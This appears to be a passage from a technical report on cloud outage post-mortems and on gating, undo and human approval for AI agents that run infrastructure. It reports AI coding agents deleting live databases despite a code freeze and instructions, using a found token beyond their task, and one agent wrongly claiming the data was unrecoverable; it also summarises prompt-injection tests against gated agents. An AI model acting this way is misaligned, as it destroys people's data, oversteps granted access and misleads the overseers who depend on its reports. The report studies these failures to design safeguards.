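A second post-mortem from Cloudflare (2025) covers an outage on 5 December. Engineers were gradually releasing a protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, which is meant for disabling a faulty rule quickly and takes effect on every server within seconds. Cloudflare had never used the switch on this type of rule. The older routing software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read its missing result and returned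 errors. The outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. A kill switch has to act everywhere at once in an emergency, but turning off the testing tool wasn't urgent and could have been done in stages.

### An empty address record at Amazon

Many of Amazon's cloud services depend on its DynamoDB database. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation with no learned component erased DynamoDB's address for a whole region on 19 October 2025.

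A program called the planner regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

That night, one enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up to delete old ones. The slow enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now live, and the region's address record became empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

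Either repeating the check at each write or forbidding deletion of the plan in use would have prevented this. SOL's expiry times for predictions guard against a similar problem. An invariant requiring a running service to have at least one address would have caught the error whatever its cause.

DynamoDB was unreachable for nearly three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This resembled a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers took until 5:28 in the morning to clear it by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines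 that manage the leases.

Another backlog then delayed network connections for new virtual machines. Health checks on Amazon's load balancers began to fail for machines that were working properly, and the automation took those machines out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

The customer support site's fallback also failed. It was designed to bypass an account service if that service did not respond successfully, but it did not check whether the answers were valid. The service returned invalid answers, so the bypass never triggered and the site locked out legitimate customers.

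AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove after failed health checks, a throttle that responds to queue length, and tests of the lease recovery process.

### A policy change that reached every Google region

Google's Service Control checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page, reproduces Google's full report on how these checks failed on 12 June 2025.

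On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout, so the regional releases never tested it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in all of them. A shorter report from Google (2025) attributes the bad policy to an automated quota update. Neither report mentions a learned component.

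The missing guards were error handling, staged release of the data, and a feature flag, which keeps new code switched off until engineers gradually enable it. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

The off switch, or "red button", that engineers had built for the new check did work. They found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the switch in every region within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours. In the Iowa region, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, which delayed recovery by nearly another hour. Service Control had no randomised backoff, which would have made each copy wait a random and growing time before trying again.

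Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

Google has had similar disruptions since. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models use. Customers got errors for almost two hours because the filter had lost capacity, not because of a fault in the models. In August, fibre maintenance unexpectedly reduced network capacity in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed to spread the traffic over other links. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) reports that this disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

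The longest Google outage in this section began on 20 October 2026, when a cable fault cut power to a data centre in the company's London region. The centre has two main power feeds, but engineers had disconnected the second for repairs. An automatic controller was supposed to start the generators if both feeds failed. Its sensors were on the supply side of the breaker, so they still detected voltage on the disconnected feed, and the generators never started. The standby controller ran the same logic, so it failed in the same way. Staff tried to switch remotely to another supply, but the controller blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries, which last about five minutes, ran out. Services were disrupted for just over six hours.

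A sensor on the servers' side of the breaker would have shown that the servers had no outside power. Queue length can mislead a load balancer's monitor in the same way.

### AI agents that deleted live data

The automation that failed at Amazon was meant to keep a service healthy. Some engineers now want AI agents to do more of this work, including responding first when something breaks. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares such agents to the automation in a control system and considers them the most complex software anyone has built. In most publicised losses so far, though, the agent was doing a programming task and had access to live systems.

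In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without approval. But the agent could disregard that instruction because it was only text, and no guard blocked the command.

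The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Vanlightly notes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it. An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback, so the explanation repeated in news reports, that it had "panicked", is also weak evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and SFist (2025) adds that it promised better rollback.

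The facts of a December 2025 case at Amazon are more disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and no second person had to approve the change.

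Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

In both accounts, the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with them. But its reply does not address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. If that report is accurate, the agent's decision was part of the cause. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

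In the best-documented case of 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, it deleted both in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day as lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

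According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when its login details didn't match, and it deleted a storage volume without asking first. Botcrawl relays Crane's claim that the agent searched unrelated files, found an access token for Railway and used it on the wrong volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), Railway helped bring about a happy ending.

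The agent made a serious mistake by guessing when it should have stopped. But any of three guards would have limited the damage: a token that worked only in the test environment, a delay before deletion became permanent, or backups that the same request could not delete.

Antipov (2026) reports a similar case in July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a TV show's finished season. Little is known about either case beyond press reports.

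### Do the same gaps recur?

The table shows which of four gaps were present in each of the main cases: software that accepted bad data because it came from inside the company, a change that reached the whole network without a staged rollout, permissions broader than the task required, and a recovery path that depended on the failed system.

| Incident | What was involved | Duration | Trusted internal data | No stages | Permissions too wide | Recovery depended on failed system |
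|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Ordinary automation | 3 hours | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | Ordinary automation | 3 hours, 14.5 in all | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Ordinary automation supplying a learned model | 3 hours, 5.6 in all | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Engineers' use of a kill switch | 25 minutes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
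| Google's Gemini filter, February 2026 | Configuration change | 2 hours | Not reported | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Google Oregon, August 2026 | Ordinary automation | 2.4 hours | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Google London, October 2026 | Ordinary automation | 6.1 hours | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Replit, July 2025 | AI agent | Not reported | No | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon Kiro, December 2025 | AI agent; Amazon blames user error | 13 hours, as reported | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
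| PocketOS, April 2026 | AI agent | 30 hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Misplaced trust in internal data contributed to five of the seven outages that did not involve an agent. Simple checks, such as rejecting a feature file with more than 200 entries or a policy with blank fields, would have caught most of these errors.

Three changes went out everywhere at once. Cloudflare could probably have prevented its worldwide outage in November by sending each bot-detection file to a few data centres for five minutes first, because its automated test detected the fault within about three minutes of the first errors. The usual reason for releasing everywhere at once is speed, and Cloudflare does need to respond quickly to new bots, but this step would have delayed new bot detection by only five minutes.

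Excessive permissions appear in all three agent cases and in none of the others, probably because ordinary automation runs fixed code for one job, while an agent can use any access it has or finds. However, an agent without access to a live database can't delete it, so its mistakes don't make the news. The publicised cases would therefore almost all involve broad permissions even if most agents had narrow ones.

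Recovery problems affected both groups. At PocketOS, the backups were lost with the database. In both Cloudflare outages, security systems kept engineers from reaching the tools they needed, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). At Amazon, engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could finish restoring DynamoDB.

The guards themselves failed in several cases. Cloudflare's outages involved a memory limit and a kill switch, and Google's involved a quota check, a safety filter and a backup power controller. A runtime safety envelope adds more guards, so engineers have to decide in advance what the system should do when each one fails.

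These cases are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Operators tend to publish post-mortems only for large failures. AWS lists seven public summaries of events between August 2019 and October 2025. Agent failures become known mainly when the victim complains publicly or an employee talks to a reporter. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products for AI and has an interest in a high number. Failures that guards catch rarely become public. Azure's figure for the automatic indexes it removed is one of the few published counts of mistakes that a guard corrected.

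### What the operators changed

Cloudflare has made the most extensive changes. In December 2025, it put a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" ahead of all other work, and it finished the programme in May 2026. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, and that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

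If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps the last good one. If it has no good file, engineers have decided for each service whether it should fail open, which lets traffic through without the check, or fail closed, which blocks it. Failing open suits a bot detector, because admitting some bots for an hour is better than taking websites offline. Google also plans to make Service Control fail open. This is reasonable for quotas, but Service Control also checks authorisation, and failing open there could give strangers access to private data. Google says it will split Service Control into separate parts, which should let it treat the two checks differently.

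Cloudflare also built backup access for engineers to 18 essential services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026. It wrote coding rules based on lessons from its outages, and AI reviewers check every proposed change against them. One rule bans the programming shortcut that caused the crash in November. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state.

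These measures address known faults, but other parts of the same company can still fail in similar ways. On 22 January 2026, while the programme was under way, an error in an automated routing policy caused a Cloudflare router in Miami to announce routes by mistake. Google had promised in June 2025 to release globally shared data gradually. Eight months later, a configuration change disrupted its Gemini filter in several regions, and Google again promised stricter rollout checks.

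After the London power failure, Google fixed the controller and began checking similar ones at its other sites. It also rewrote the emergency instructions so that staff can start the generators or change the power supply by hand before the batteries run out. Staff now practise this twice a shift.

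## Guarding AI agents that operate infrastructure

A learned congestion controller can only choose a sending rate, but an AI agent with access to a command line can restart services, redirect traffic or delete a database. In such an agent, a language model reads an alert or a log, proposes a command, and reads the result before proposing the next one. Engineers already have guards for many of these commands because people and scripts run them too, but an agent can choose and combine commands in ways that nobody has tested.

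### How an agent differs from a congestion controller

| | Learned congestion controller | AI agent operating infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | One number, such as a multiplier between a quarter and four | Any command that its permissions allow |
| Feedback | Within milliseconds or seconds | Within seconds for a crash, but perhaps months for a missing backup |
| Reversibility | A better rate usually repairs the harm within seconds | Ranges from a harmless restart to permanent loss of data |
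| Fallback | Cubic | A tested script for familiar faults, otherwise an engineer |
| Safe states | Limits on a few measurements, such as delay and loss | Partly measurable, partly dependent on what people need |

According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the company's operations agent can run anything that Azure's command-line tool can. That is too many commands for anyone to compute a shield for in advance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) therefore recommends first defining which actions an agent may take. The survey separates actions that have a well-tested rollback procedure from riskier ones such as schema migrations, which change the structure of a database's tables.

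The fallback is also slower. Cubic can take over a connection at once, but a sleeping engineer might need 15 minutes. If the agent stops halfway through a repair with several machines out of service, the remaining machines must carry the load until the engineer arrives, so a state is recoverable only if the system can survive that wait.

Some requirements are easy to write as rules that a program can check, such as keeping at least three copies of a login service running. A rule against deleting data that somebody still needs is hard to check, because the system usually has no record of who needs it. Engineers can substitute a stricter rule that a program can check, such as never deleting a storage volume unless a tested copy exists elsewhere.

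### Guards around a single command

Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines. Engineers control it with a tool called kubectl. The command `kubectl get pods` only lists the running programs, while `kubectl delete` can remove them. An agent with read-only permissions can run the first but not the second, whatever commands its language model generates. *AOI* (2026) separates permissions this way, using a read-only agent to diagnose problems and another agent to make changes, which must pass a check.

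Permissions are often too coarse to separate safe uses of a command from harmful ones. An agent that may run `kubectl scale deployment web --replicas=10` to add copies of a website can usually also set the number to 0, which takes the site offline. A policy check examines the particular change. In simulations for *OpenKedge* (2026), an agent proposed shutting down a cloud server because it had wrongly inferred that the server was unused. The policy engine checked the proposal against a live record of which systems depended on the server and rejected it. It also rejected a cut in capacity during peak traffic. Such a check can fail if the record is incomplete, and the record might omit a payroll job that uses the server only once a month.

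Fixed rules can also determine how much scrutiny a command gets. *CephMaestro* (2026), an agent for the storage system Ceph, lets status queries run automatically, requires confirmation for restarts, and requires both confirmation and an audit record for deletions. The language model does not influence these risk levels, which is sensible because a model that misinterprets a command will probably misclassify its risk as well.

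A dry run tests a command without carrying it out. For example, `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f web.yaml` reports whether Kubernetes would accept the settings in a file. A dry run can catch a misspelled setting or an invalid value, but it would not catch the command that sets the website's copies to 0, because that command is valid. *GuardedAct*, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), goes further by simulating how a repair would affect dependent services. If its confidence that the repair could be rolled back is too low, it passes the decision to a person.

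Commands that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful change. The command `kubectl drain node-7` moves all work off one machine. Draining one machine in a cluster of 50 removes 2% of the capacity, but an agent that drains every machine stops the whole service. A guard therefore has to count changes as well as check each one, for instance by allowing at most two drained machines at a time.

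The command that runs must also be the one that passed the checks. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes what can go wrong when a response gets lost. Suppose an agent gets approval to add 10 servers, and the connection fails before the cloud service confirms the change. The agent tries again, and the company ends up with 20 new servers. *KedgeFlow* attaches a single-use allowance to each approval, and any replacement approval shares that allowance, so the repeated request can't add a second batch.

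### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Even a well-checked repair may fail. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents that can try a repair, undo it if it makes matters worse, and try another. Separate agents detect the fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change the system.

STRATUS first calculates how severe the problem is:

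severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of service targets the system is missing, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If every weight is 1, a system with eight alerts, three missed targets and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 12. A complete outage has infinite severity.

The repair agent then runs a sequence of commands, and STRATUS compares the severity before and after. It keeps the repair only if

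severity after ≤ severity before.

The severity may rise during the attempt. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state.

STRATUS saves the state of each object before changing it, so that the undo agent can restore these states in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes well, because engineers give Kubernetes a description of the system they want and it adjusts the running system to match. Undoing a change mostly means supplying the old description. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones that it can. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

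Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt leaves the severity above its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt has a limited number of commands (20 in practice), and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because restoring an old setting doesn't recall an email, recover an order a customer failed to place, or reliably end a metastable failure. Chen and colleagues also concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

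The guarantee also applies only at the end of each attempt. The other agents never act on the state with a severity of 30, but customers are affected by it until the undo is complete. The severity formula can also miss damage. Deleting a backup might trigger no alert, so the severity would stay the same, and deleting the alert rules would lower it. The agent should not have permission to do either.

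### Do undo and retry help?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on simulated cloud failures. It repaired 9 of 13 in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 6 for the best rival. It repaired only 2 when limited to one attempt, and 3 when it could retry but not undo failed attempts. The sample is small, but the improvement from adding undo suggests that failed repairs often made later ones harder. The full version averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt.

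STRATUS also repaired 9 of 18 failures (50%) in ITBench, where the best rival's success rate was 9%. This result is less impressive than it looks because in eight of the problems, STRATUS cleared the failure by restarting programs one by one. Restarting worked because the benchmark's artificial faults did not survive it, but it would not have fixed a wrong setting or a broken disk.

A later and harder benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026), tested agents on 90 failures, three times each. It then repeated the tests with brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

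| Agent and model | Repaired, no disturbances | Repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

STRATUS scored highest without disturbances, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo and retry. With disturbances, it scored well below Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, possibly because an unrelated crash can raise the severity just as a good repair finishes, so STRATUS undoes the repair. An engineer could reduce this risk by measuring severity over several minutes. Newer models would probably score higher across the table.

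Agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. Some learned from a failed attempt, but others applied a familiar remedy that removed the symptoms without revealing the cause. An operator should therefore be cautious about treating a cleared alarm as proof of a repair. *Incident-Arena* (2026) checks repairs with a program that does not use a language model, either under continuing traffic or after the affected service restarts. These benchmark scores measure how often agents succeed, but not how often a failed repair made the outage worse, which an operator would also want to know.

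### Which rules a gate can enforce

STRATUS evaluates a repair after trying it, which is too late for actions that cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates, which check each command or request before it takes effect. A gate can allow the agent's proposed action, block it or substitute another, based on that action and those that have already run.

Ray proves that a gate with reliable information can enforce a rule without blocking compliant agents only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the gate's memory can track the relevant history. A limit of five deletions a day meets both conditions, since the gate can count deletions and block the sixth. A rule that the agent may change nothing after an engineer revokes its access also meets them.

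A gate that checks each command before it runs can't enforce a rule that every drained machine must eventually return to service. When the agent proposes draining a machine, the gate can't determine whether the agent will later bring it back. If the gate allows the command, the machine may stay out forever, and if it blocks the command, it also stops agents that would have complied. Schedulers have the same liveness problem with waiting tasks. A practical substitute is to forbid a second drain until the first machine is back, so that at most one machine is missing if the agent never returns it.

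Some rules also depend on facts that a program can't look up, such as whether a volume contains personal data. A gate then needs a judge, often another language model, which will sometimes be wrong. A stricter judge misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. When Ray set the permitted miss rate at 5%, the calibration method made every judge block everything, because it needs at least 19 harmful instructions to certify that rate and each calibration set had only 17 or 18. At 10%, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions.

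### Why a gate changes what it measures

Blocking an agent's proposal changes what the agent does next, so engineers can't reliably estimate a gate's value by recording proposals without a gate and counting how many dangerous ones it would have stopped. Suppose a disk is full and the gate refuses to let the agent delete a volume. One agent might report the problem to an engineer, while another might propose deleting a different volume. Records made without the gate can be identical for both agents, because neither was ever refused. Ray proves that, in general, engineers cannot determine from such records how much intervention safety will require.

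Ray also ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks whose inputs contained planted text meant to redirect the agent. Agents that operate infrastructure are exposed to this kind of attack because they read incident tickets and logs that outsiders can influence.

| | Successful attacks | Actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
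| Stricter gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance. In a comparison of 389 tasks, each run with and without a gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. Random differences between runs might account for some of them, but this is still the right comparison to make. Running a gate in shadow mode would miss any such change, because the gate wouldn't block anything.

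### Predicting trouble early enough to recover

Blocking an action also helps little if the agent has no safe alternative. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, presents a guardrail that predicts whether an action will make failure unavoidable and, if so, replaces the action. The guardrail is called ReGuard but is unrelated to the tool of the same name that searches for failures in congestion controllers.

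Let the margin be the distance from failure, such as a shopper's budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The guardrail estimates

V(s) = max (smallest margin reached from state s onwards),

where the maximum is over all the strategies available. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The remaining states correspond to a shield's winning region. The researchers train the monitor and the fallback together by reinforcement learning, so that the monitor intervenes while the fallback still has time to act.

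In one test, an agent had to bring a cart of seven items costing $469.89 within a $50 budget, and it could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The two cheapest items left cost $16.99 and $34.00, or $50.99 together, so the agent was certain to exceed the budget even though it had two removals left. A check on the final purchase would have come too late to help. The guardrail removed a different set of five items and finished at $40.94.

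It stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while smaller models without it did so for four or five. In a simulated driving test, it reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 85% for a version with perfect information about the car's surroundings. A guard that simply stopped the car when it detected danger did not raise the success rate. Adding a fallback barely helped, because the guard's monitor checked only one step ahead and often reacted too late.

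The new guardrail overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. Its monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. The guardrail also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. This is a serious obstacle for infrastructure, where the consequences may depend on thousands of connected programs. Clark and colleagues want to turn their benchmark into a training environment for agents, which might provide such a simulator for common faults. For now, a tested script is probably a safer fallback than a learned one.

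### How much risk remains

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a destructive error. The chance of at least one such error in a day is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%.

If a gate stops 95% of these errors, whatever kind they are, the chance per action falls to 0.005% and the daily risk to 2.5%. That still means about nine destructive errors a year, down from about 180, so the operator needs both a gate and backups that the agent can't reach.

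The 2.5% figure assumes that the gate's misses are independent of the agent's errors, which may not be true. An agent might mistake a live database for a test one because of a misleading name, and a judge that reads the same name could too. If the gate stops only half of the errors that the agent actually makes, the daily risk is 22%. Blocked agents may also try again. If each blocked error led to three more destructive attempts, and the gate had a separate 5% chance of missing each, the daily risk would be about 9%.

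*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents for network operations that need several separate model runs to agree on critical decisions and that have every plan checked against fixed safety rules afterward. The fixed rules are probably the more valuable check, since several runs can make the same mistake. The paper reports that no harmful action reached production without appropriate verification. That is encouraging, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for safeguards such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

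### When a person has to approve

Cloud providers rely heavily on human approval, although their rules differ. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes for the Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults. In Review mode, the agent might propose restarting a slow service, and an administrator clicks "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and then reports what it did. There is also a read-only mode for agents that only monitor. The run mode does not change the agent's permissions, so even an autonomous agent can't restart a service without access to it.

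Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents on live systems, but new incident response plans in Azure SRE Agent start in Autonomous mode unless the operator changes the setting. This default is looser than the one Microsoft described in October 2025, when its *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* stated that the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit approval. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so actions such as sending an email need no approval unless the operator adds a separate check.

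Amazon's equivalent, the AWS DevOps Agent, gained the ability to make changes in August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes documentation that requires approval for every change. The standard permissions, defined in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allow almost everything except changes to accounts, identities and access rights, but they are only an upper limit. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, and only if the operation is on AWS's list of supported actions. In Takayama's test, the agent restored a missing network route after approval but could not restore a deleted firewall rule, because that operation was not on the list.

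The AWS agent also refuses to delete resources such as servers, storage buckets and database tables, even with an operator's approval, so the operator has to delete them personally. These rules date from August, and AWS has since moved towards giving agents more autonomy, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026).

The main argument for human approval is that a person may know something that the agent and its gate do not, such as that a customer is using a supposed test database. A person is also less likely to make the same mistake as a language model. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors that pass the gate in the earlier example, the daily risk falls from 2.5% to 0.5%.

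The argument against having people review every request is that they cannot do it carefully. Reviewing 500 requests a day at one minute each would take more than eight hours. Chen and colleagues argue that human engineers already struggle to keep up with modern clouds. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would see 999 harmless requests for every destructive one and would probably start approving requests by habit. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* gives a similar warning about false alarms. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the risk at 2.5% and delays urgent repairs.

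Human approval seems most useful for the few actions that nobody can undo. If there are ten of these a day, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. The request should state the consequences, because "delete volume 12" gives the reviewer little to judge. A better request would add that the volume holds the live customer database and its only backup.

Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then allowing the agent to act alone on patterns that the operator consistently approves. This works well for harmless actions, but the approvals are weak evidence about rare errors. If an operator has approved 20 proposals out of 20, the true share of bad proposals could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 proposals without an error, and the operator would have to judge each one correctly.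 Few operators will see that many examples of one repair in a month, so they should test that they can undo the repair before letting the agent make it alone.
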